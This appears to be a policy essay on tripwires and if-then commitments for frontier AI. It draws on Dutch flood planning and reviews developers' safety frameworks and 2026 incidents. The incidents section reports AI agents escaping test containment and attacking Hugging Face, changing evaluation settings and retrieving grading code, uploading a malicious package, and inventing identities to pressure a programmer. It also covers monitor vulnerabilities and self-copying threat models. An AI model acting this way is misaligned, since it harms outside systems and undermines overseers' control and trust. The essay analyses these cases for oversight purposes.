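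Haasnoot and colleagues used simulations to estimate when different signposts would reveal a severe change in the Dutch climate, with 4°C of warming by 2100. Sea level would give a signal by about 2035 on average. The yearly shortage of rain would give one between about 2025 and 2035 in half of the simulations, and average summer river flow between about 2035 and 2045. Extreme river floods, like floods in the harbor town's center, are too rare to reveal a trend in time, so planners can watch average flows instead.

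The researchers also suggest grading signals by the chance that a trend like the observed one would appear if nothing had really changed. A signal is strong if this chance is below 5 percent, moderate between 5 and 15 percent, and weak up to about 25 percent. A weak signal can be enough to start research or preparations, while expensive construction normally calls for a strong one. But if construction takes 20 to 30 years and being late would be disastrous, planners may have to build on a weak signal, or before there is any signal.

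Counting small events can also give an earlier warning. In the harbor town, storm tides that wet the quay will become common before those that flood the streets. AI developers could count near misses, such as a model's attempts to get around its restrictions. But one stormy decade can set off the trigger long before the town needs a new wall, and a calm decade can delay the warning. On real coasts, a trigger set low enough that it is almost certain to go off before the damage may go off decades too early.

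AI data arrive much faster than sea-level data, but the lead times are also shorter. In January 2026, METR estimated the task length for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, with an uncertainty range of 2.8 to 12.2 hours, so the top of the range was about 2.3 times the estimate. If the doubling time fell from three months to 1.5, the new trend would take 3.6 months to get that far above the old one, and task lengths would have grown fivefold by then. A developer that waited for proof of the change would lose nearly a third of a 12-month lead time.

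### What a complete tripwire states

A tripwire is a trigger with a response fixed in advance. If the written version omits who decides or when the response must be ready, people will have to settle those questions after the trigger is reached. The table shows a complete tripwire for the secure data center. Its 12-month lead time allows one month between tests, two weeks for testing, two weeks for the decision and ten months for construction.

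| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Signpost | The length of software task that the developer's best model, released or not, completes half the time |
| Level | 10 hours, which counts as reached if the top of the range of uncertainty passes it |
| Who measures | An outside evaluator, every month, with access to unreleased models |
| Who decides | A named executive, within two weeks of the result; if the executive does nothing, the response begins |
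| Response | The developer finishes the secure data center and moves the weights there |
| Deadline | Ten months after the decision; if a model reaches 160 hours first, the developer stops training until the data center is ready |
| Standing down | Two independent evaluators agree that the measurement was wrong or that the danger is not real, and the developer publishes their reasons |

The second row sets the burden of proof. Claude Opus 4.5 would have set off this tripwire because the top of its range was above 10 hours, but not if the rule had used the central estimate of 5.3 hours. Using the top of the range is more cautious and will cause more false alarms, which is acceptable if $M$ is much larger than $F$.

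An outside evaluator must also be able to publish enough for others to check its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this can be. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence and publish its overall conclusions about risk. But to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a tripwire that relies on such evidence should specify who makes the decision when the evidence is unclear.

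A policy needs separate conditions for relaxing a response because a lower test score is weak evidence that a danger has passed. AI companies rarely lose the ability to build what they have already built, so a lower score is more likely to come from a harder test or a model performing below its ability. Better reasons for relaxing a response are that the original measurement was mistaken, that defenses have improved, or that the model's ability turned out to do less harm than people feared.

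The people who must respond also need to accept the tripwire beforehand. When the Dutch Delta Programme designed its monitoring system, some participants doubted that it added anything, since the programme already reviewed its plans every six years. Haasnoot and colleagues found that explaining why they had chosen each signpost was important to winning acceptance. Their final list gives the reason for each main signpost and usually names who will monitor it.

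### Whether to fix the response in advance

Sarma and colleagues propose that reaching a trigger, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help, should lead only to a reassessment. They doubt automatic responses partly because earlier milestones, such as AI passing professional exams, changed policy so little. They also argue that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. A new hacking ability, for instance, may matter less if attackers face other obstacles or if defenders benefit from it just as much.

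The history is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments had not promised to do anything when a model passed a professional exam. Their inaction shows what happens when no response is tied to a milestone, but we can learn little from it about whether a promised response would have worked.

The argument about circumstances is stronger. Suppose a model sets off the data-center tripwire, but anyone can already download an equally capable one. Guarding the weights would then achieve little, and the money might do more good protecting hospitals and power grids. A strictly automatic rule would still require spending it on data-center security.

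The main argument for if-then commitments is that people make worse judgments under pressure. A developer is likely to reach a trigger just when it has its most valuable model, with rivals close behind and investors expecting a release. The people deciding whether to pause may stand to lose a lot of money if they do. They will also have plausible reasons to put off a pause, since the test may have been flawed or the safeguard may be nearly finished. They can choose a response more fairly before they know who will be ahead. This argument is based on incentives, and the best test of it is how developers have behaved at their own thresholds.

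Leaving the response open also takes time. If a reassessment adds three months to the data center's 12-month lead time, the trigger has to fall from 10 hours to 5 when task length doubles every three months. With a doubling every 1.5 months, it has to fall from 38 minutes to 9. Keeping the response flexible therefore means accepting earlier alarms and more false ones. Kolt and colleagues add that human oversight may be too slow or too limited for problems that spread across many connected systems. They suggest automated oversight may become necessary, despite its own risks.

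Even when a policy fixes the response, people can still dispute whether a model has reached the trigger. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had probably met it already. Developers have more reason to contest the measurement when the response is more burdensome.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sarma and colleagues also want security measures to follow demonstrated abilities, and want officials to test for those abilities before a model is released. The Delta Programme shows that reassessment can be a sensible first response to an early warning. When experts saw signs that the sea might rise faster than expected, the programme commissioned research and kept its construction schedule. It could wait to change the schedule because it had decades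 to respond.

AI developers could combine the two approaches by making the first steps automatic and the later ones a strong default. An alarm would immediately trigger further tests and preparations, which are cheap and easy to reverse. The expensive steps would follow on schedule unless a named person published a reason to change them and proposed an alternative that would protect people at least as well. This leaves room for judgment but makes doing nothing harder to justify. The faster AI advances, the more of the response has to be automatic, because an ability that doubles every two weeks will quadruple during a four-week review.

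## What happened when AI developers reached their thresholds

People who argue for fixing responses in advance assume that developers make worse decisions once a valuable model is at stake. Planners can now check that assumption against a short record. Since May 2025, developers have strengthened safeguards and paused training, and one has told investors that it had met a threshold. For each case, planners can ask whether the developer noticed the danger in time, whether it responded as its framework said it would, and whether the framework had covered the problem in advance.

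### The current frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 (OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026) | 3, September 2025 |
| Thresholds | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that replaces research staff or doubles the pace of progress | "High" and "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and loss of control |
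| Response | Company plans for security, monitoring and alignment checks; stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A safety case before release, and security matched to the level |
| Who decides | Company leaders; outsiders review the risk reports | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Company governance bodies |

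Mengesha credits the frameworks with naming who decides and which documents the deciders must see. But in all three, the company that wants to use or sell the model also judges whether the model has reached a threshold.

### Which revisions tightened the promises

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, promised a pause if the company's safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The new version separates the company's own plans from stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for all developers but says it cannot adopt alone. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) summarizes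 Anthropic's reasons: capability thresholds had proved blurrier than expected, regulation was slow, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements by itself.

This weakened the central promise, because Anthropic no longer promised to stop on its own whenever its safeguards were not ready. The same revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), strengthened Anthropic's duty to explain itself, with sections on regular risk reports and outside review of them. Anthropic reached version 3.4 less than five months later. By then, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), it had also changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

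OpenAI's second framework also became stricter in some ways and looser in others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for deciding that a risk had been sufficiently reduced. But the company dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracked and removed the two lowest risk levels, which had given outsiders a rough idea of how close a model was to the serious ones. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

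Google DeepMind's revisions mostly tightened its framework, which had started out the vaguest of the three. In February 2025, the company matched security levels to its capability levels. That September, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses. It says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers do the same.

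An adaptive policy should change as people learn, so frequent revision is not itself a fault, but it is suspect when a developer revises a threshold just as its models reach it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will move the threshold or find a reason to ignore the event. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, the frameworks work as statements of intent that company leaders interpret as they go.

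### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which it had never used before. These included tighter security for the model's weights and automatic filters, called classifiers, that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could give a novice dangerous help, but it activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections*, 2025).

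This is the closest any developer has come to a tripwire working as written. Anthropic had named the danger in advance, interpreted an ambiguous test result cautiously, and had the safeguards running on the day of release. The response also cost the company fairly little, since it could still sell the model. But Anthropic met its security standard in time partly by lowering it. Eight days before the release, version 2.2 of its policy narrowed the standard so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights.

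The safeguards proved harder to keep working than to switch on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that nobody at the company had noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then raised its estimate of the past risk, though only to "low". The classifiers were a main part of the 2025 safeguards, so the promised response was probably incomplete for much of the following year. Anthropic's framework specified when to start the safeguards, but nobody had an equally good way to tell when they had stopped working.

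### Models that broke out of their tests

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. In a separate episode that month, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

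Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar accidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

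Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a fifth case, from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

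Developers had not planned for these break-ins in their frameworks. The thresholds mostly concern what a model could do after release, or what a criminal could do with it. The break-ins happened before release, during the kind of testing that developers rely on to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. A cybersecurity threshold could have alerted OpenAI that its agents were able to attack a company, but not that the test environment would fail to contain them. Mengesha had pointed out a related gap: no framework included a response to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but does not then improve itself.

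The developers also noticed too late, after the models had reached outside systems. Better monitoring might have stopped the models sooner. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems.

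Outside reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

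### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company said it would introduce safeguards earlier in development and strengthen its monitoring, and that these steps were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

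The second pause came a month later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains those models without any live connection. Its strongest models continually search the containment for holes, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

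The incidents prompted faster action than any threshold had. They were also easier to interpret, because it is clearer whether a model has reached the internet than whether its abilities are "critical", which people can argue about for weeks. But developers can respond to an incident only after it happens, and the first pause did not prevent the second breach. OpenAI's new controls give it a tested way to stop quickly, which the old framework lacked.

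OpenAI's decision to rewrite the framework as models neared its highest level, critical, is harder to judge. There were reasons to update it, since most of the document dated from 2023 and the break-ins had shown that it missed an important danger. But the strictest requirements applied at the critical level, so OpenAI was reconsidering them just when they were about to matter. If the new version has weaker requirements at that level, OpenAI will not have kept its original promise when it first mattered.

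### AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

Anthropic's framework did account for the possibility that AI might speed up AI research. AI meets the company's threshold if it doubles the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

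From the start, Anthropic had trouble measuring how far AI could automate research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly broad questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

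In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work a good deal, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version, in which the central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and criticized the public wording. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. The public wording was accurate but suggested more distance from the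 threshold than Anthropic's own numbers did.

### What METR found

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on unreleased models, training compute, hiring and the use of AI. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. The table gives their estimates of how fast progress was compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

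| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The uncertainty matters because the threshold is 2. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. The index also consists of tasks with clear answers, and models already score near the maximum on many of its tests. But METR also based its overall judgment on evidence that Anthropic redacted, which may be stronger than the public figures.

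*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. An outside planner who waited for releases would have noticed this signpost late.

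METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

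Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, shows how such a large gain for researchers could only double progress. Suppose 40 percent of progress in an ordinary year comes from more computing and 60 percent from better methods. If computing keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double total progress, because (200 − 40) / 60 ≈ 2.7.

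Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor ($L$) and computing power for experiments ($C$). In a simple model that gives them equal weight, research output is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times C}$. If $C$ stays fixed, 2.7 times the output takes about 7 times the labor (2.7²). Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to roughly 10 because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

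This estimate depends on a rough model, and its agreement with the staff polls could be a coincidence. But if it is even approximately right, a threshold based on overall progress gives a late warning, because AI will have transformed researchers' work well before progress doubles. Anthropic could add an earlier trigger based on how much labor AI replaces, measured in controlled experiments instead of polls. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

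METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Larsen and Dean had proposed an audit of that split as a signpost, but an evaluator who depends on a developer's permission can measure only what the developer agrees to show.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic disclosed its position in stages, in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos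 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

A trigger that counts expectations can go off earlier. Suppose the pace of progress rises steadily over twelve months, from the old rate to three times that rate. The pace reaches double the old rate after six months, but the company doesn't complete two years' progress in one year until the end of the twelve months. A trigger based on observed yearly progress would therefore go off six months late, and any delay in testing would make it later still.

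Anthropic gives up the chance for others to check its decision. METR could compare an observed speed-up with benchmark scores, even if it could not publish all of them. But a forecast depends on judgment about models that do not exist yet, and forecasts were among the material Anthropic redacted. The company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. A developer with this much freedom could announce a threshold early to seem responsible, or late to avoid the consequences, and outsiders could not easily tell.

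Developers could keep most of the advantage by recording their forecasts with an outside evaluator every few months. Each forecast would state the expected speed-up, the date and the evidence that would show it was wrong. The evaluator could publish the forecasts and their outcomes once the forecasts were no longer commercially sensitive. After a few rounds, people would know whether a company's forecasts were reliable enough to use as a trigger.

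Anthropic's response was less definite than the announcement. Its policy includes plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and carry out ambitious security research and systematic alignment checks. But Anthropic told investors only that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The company had anticipated the danger in its framework and acted on a forecast instead of waiting for proof. However, it had no tripwire in the full sense, because nobody had specified what had to be in place by what date.

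### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment.

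On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant that AI was helping to build its successors.

The two accounts may be compatible. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while other parts of the work become harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The lab may also have sped up after its October analysis. But a regulator who read only the report would have concluded that no trigger was near, even though the interview might have suggested that one was. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also measure progress with different indexes, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the companies is real. Having the same outside evaluator apply a common definition at both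 companies would help more than another statement from either.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the company's filing in late October to mean that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. But on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

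Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, but the responses that Zinner lists from the policy do not include a delay. Amodei presents the company's actions as first steps toward rules he wants for all developers, including limits on the speed of self-improvement. He still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

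The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods, and rivals do not have to wait.

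The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that could be wrong, but it is a useful warning against judging a pause by its length. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if engineers use them to finish protections that would otherwise have come after the AI model. Anthropic has not said publicly which protections must be ready before training starts. Unless it does, outsiders will be unable to tell in January whether the delay achieved its purpose.

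### A small and self-selected record

These cases come from a handful of companies, mostly from two. The developers chose which thresholds to write, usually measured their own models, and decided much of what the public would learn. Suppose developers handled five thresholds well and five badly, and disclosed four of the good cases and two of the bad ones. The record would show a success rate of two-thirds, when the true rate was half. Accidents bias the record toward failures, because a break-in at another company is harder to keep quiet than a threshold that staff decided not to count. So planners can't use the record to estimate how often developers keep their promises.

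Anthropic strengthened its safeguards on evidence that was only suggestive, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training for eleven days. These cases are evidence against the claim that competition makes such steps impossible. The record also gives some support to people who doubt automatic responses, because no framework's own rule forced a developer to stop training in any of the disclosed cases, and accidents and the judgment of company leaders had more influence.

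Along with the training delay, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If it maintains the pause while rivals sell models of similar ability, that will be much stronger evidence that its safety policy holds up than a safeguard that let the company release its product on schedule.

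## Keeping commitments binding among rivals and open to revision

Anthropic can end its pause on new releases whenever it chooses, because the pause is a voluntary promise. If rivals start taking its customers, its leaders will have a commercial reason to decide that the filters are good enough. A promise that nobody could change would remove that temptation, but it could tie a company to a test that no longer suits newer models. Planners need promises that people can revise when they learn something new, but not simply because keeping them has become expensive.

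Outsiders can rarely tell why a company has revised a safety commitment. Anthropic may have narrowed its security standard in May 2025 because it had learned that the old one was unrealistic, or because it wanted to release a model eight days later.

### Rules for changing the rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules about how people must behave from rules about how to change those rules. In a chapter of the book by Marchau and colleagues, Jesse Sowell uses this distinction to study "planned adaptation", in which an organization commits to revising its rules and to producing the knowledge needed to revise them well. Four of his examples suggest ways to separate revising a commitment in response to new knowledge from backing away from it.

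After a flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands in 1953, engineers worked out how high and strong the sea defenses had to be, but nobody set up a system for updating those requirements until 1995. A law passed that year fixed the level of safety and required a review every five years of the engineering needed to achieve it. Engineers could then call for a higher dike without reopening the argument about how much risk was acceptable. The Dutch now also review the safety standards, but only every 12 years. An AI developer could likewise fix its accepted level of risk for several years and let its evaluators replace an outdated test at any time. Any proposal to accept more risk would then be easy to recognize.

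Regulators in the United States and the European Union review their limits on airborne particles on a fixed schedule. Nobody has to request these reviews, so holding one does not suggest that somebody wants to escape the rule. But a schedule does not guarantee prompt action. The EU introduced its standards about nine years after the United States, partly because of its review process, even though both worked from the same science. AI may also change too much between scheduled reviews, so developers need additional reviews after serious incidents.

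In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, while a separate regulator makes the rules. The board used to belong to the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it independent after officials resisted its recommendations. The regulator's staff can help with some investigations but cannot take part in deciding the probable cause. METR has done similar work on AI incidents, but only when developers gave it access.

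The regional registries that distribute internet addresses count an objection to a policy change only if the objector explains it. Agreement often requires support from more than 70 percent of the people who contribute credible arguments. Members who missed the discussion then get another chance to object, and in most regions the registry's board checks that everyone followed the procedure. AI developers could similarly publish a proposed change two months ahead and answer objections in writing. In OpenAI's *our principles*, the company promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, but nobody can object beforehand if the explanation comes after the change. The registries have an easier task because nearly everyone involved wants the same network to work.

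A developer can also make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen it. Stricter rules could apply at once, while looser ones would need notice, an outside review, and a delay until the next model. With that delay, Anthropic's narrower security standard would not have covered Claude Opus 4. But mistaken restrictions pile up, and a company that expects to be stuck with a rule may not adopt it. Developers could reduce this problem by letting measures they adopted in a hurry expire after six months unless renewed, though this would be a bad way to treat their main safeguards.

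### Cooperation near an unknown threshold

Good rules for revision may not be enough if a developer's rivals make no similar promises. Mengesha compares the problem to experiments in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg. Group members chose how much to contribute to a shared effort, and all of them suffered a large loss if the total was too small to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

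In a hypothetical game, ten players can each pay up to 20 units into a fund, and each loses 50 units if the fund falls short of a threshold.

- **The threshold is 100, and everyone knows it.** A player who expects the other nine to pay 10 each can avoid losing 50 by paying 10 as well.
- **The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150.** Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. This is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the player who pays it. Each player does best by paying nothing, so all ten lose 50, although they could have been safe for 15 each.
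- **The threshold is between 90 and 110.** Each unit in that range now lowers the chance of disaster by 5 points and is worth 2.5 to the player who pays it. Paying makes sense again, as long as the others pay too.

In this example, players can sustain cooperation once the range is narrower than 50 units. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in their experiment, where groups often avoided catastrophe when the uncertainty was small.

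The experiments probably understate, in some respects, how hard it is for AI companies to cooperate. The companies know much less than the participants did about where the danger lies, and some of their leaders doubt that there is a threshold at all. They can also profit from moving ahead while the public bears most of the damage. On the other hand, there are only a few leading companies, they can watch one another's releases for years, and governments can punish them. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can undermine cooperation, but they cannot show how likely AI companies are to cooperate.

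Companies could respond by agreeing on a limit that everyone can see. But crossing it would not itself cause a disaster, so they would need another reason to respect it. In the second case above, a player gains 0.5 for each unit it withholds, because it saves 1 and loses 0.5 through the added risk. A fine of more than 0.5 per unit would make contributing worthwhile, even if nobody knew where the threshold was.

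Amodei is more optimistic about competition. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it is plausible for practices that would set a company back less than losing a good researcher. A rival is less likely to stop training for months over the prospect of losing recruits.

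### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some developers have reserved the right to relax a safeguard if a competitor operates without it. Mengesha considers Anthropic's version conditional and transparent, as a robust policy should be, but points out that it weakens commitments and does not reduce the harm.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard may achieve little once a rival sells an equally capable model without it. The company that kept the safeguard would lose customers, and perhaps its influence over the industry, while the danger remained. A company may also promise more if it knows it will not have to keep the promise alone.

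The argument against letting a company relax its safeguards when a rival does is that the least careful company ends up setting the standard for everyone. Two companies could each relax their safeguards because each suspected the other had. A second unprotected model can also add to the danger. If the danger is misuse by a criminal, a second model may add little, because the criminal needs only one. But if the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, each model is a separate risk. Two models that each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster have a 19 percent chance of causing at least one.

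It may therefore be reasonable for a company to relax a filter on biology questions when anyone can download an equally capable model, but not to stop monitoring its own AI agents. The clause should also require an outside evaluator to confirm what the rival has done, and the company should restore the safeguard if the rival adopts it.

These clauses can also work in the other direction. Anthropic could promise to adopt the strict measures it recommends for the whole industry within 30 days of named competitors doing so.

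### The Scenario Response Registry

Even companies with sensible plans can respond badly to a crisis if none of them knows what the others will do. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which they would compare plans beforehand. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating membership writes a set of crisis scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans for these scenarios. Each plan states what would make the organization act, what it would do, and what resources it has committed.
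3. A public authority compares the plans, which are dated and in a standard format, and looks for gaps and overlaps.
4. The panel updates the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers. The developer plans to have the cloud company close the accounts within an hour, but the cloud company's plan gives its lawyers a day to review such a request. Each plan might look reasonable alone, but an official who read both would notice the conflict before a model escaped.

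Organizations with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing or the right to bid for government contracts. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. If a company would gain $300 million by ignoring its trigger, and the authority had a 50 percent chance of proving it, the bond would have to exceed $600 million. Few companies would volunteer that much, so a government would probably have to require it.

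Mengesha admits that the registry could fail in several ways. The scenarios might be too narrow to include the real crisis, or so numerous that nobody could prepare for them. Organizations might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and others might then feel safer than they are. Companies could press the panel to leave out awkward threats, and officials might exaggerate threats to expand their powers.

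Mengesha would start with a small registry in one country or industry, which needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. That could help organizations that want to cooperate, but it would do little to make a reluctant company keep its commitments, because a voluntary registry would probably have no large bonds.

### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53 makes developers' promises partly binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it before publishing the new version and its reasons, which it must do within 30 days.

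One advantage of the law is that it should produce evidence for better rules later. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, that the law relies on companies to manage their risks but lets government check their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which suggests that it might be hard to keep Mengesha's panel independent.

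New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which may be enough to make a company file a report but is far less than the $300 million that the developer in the earlier example would lose by holding back its model. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

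The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is closer to an adaptive plan. Developers that sign it must define in advance which risks they will not accept and reassess their frameworks at least once a year. But signing is voluntary, and developers choose their own risk levels.

### The White House accord and the companies' proposals

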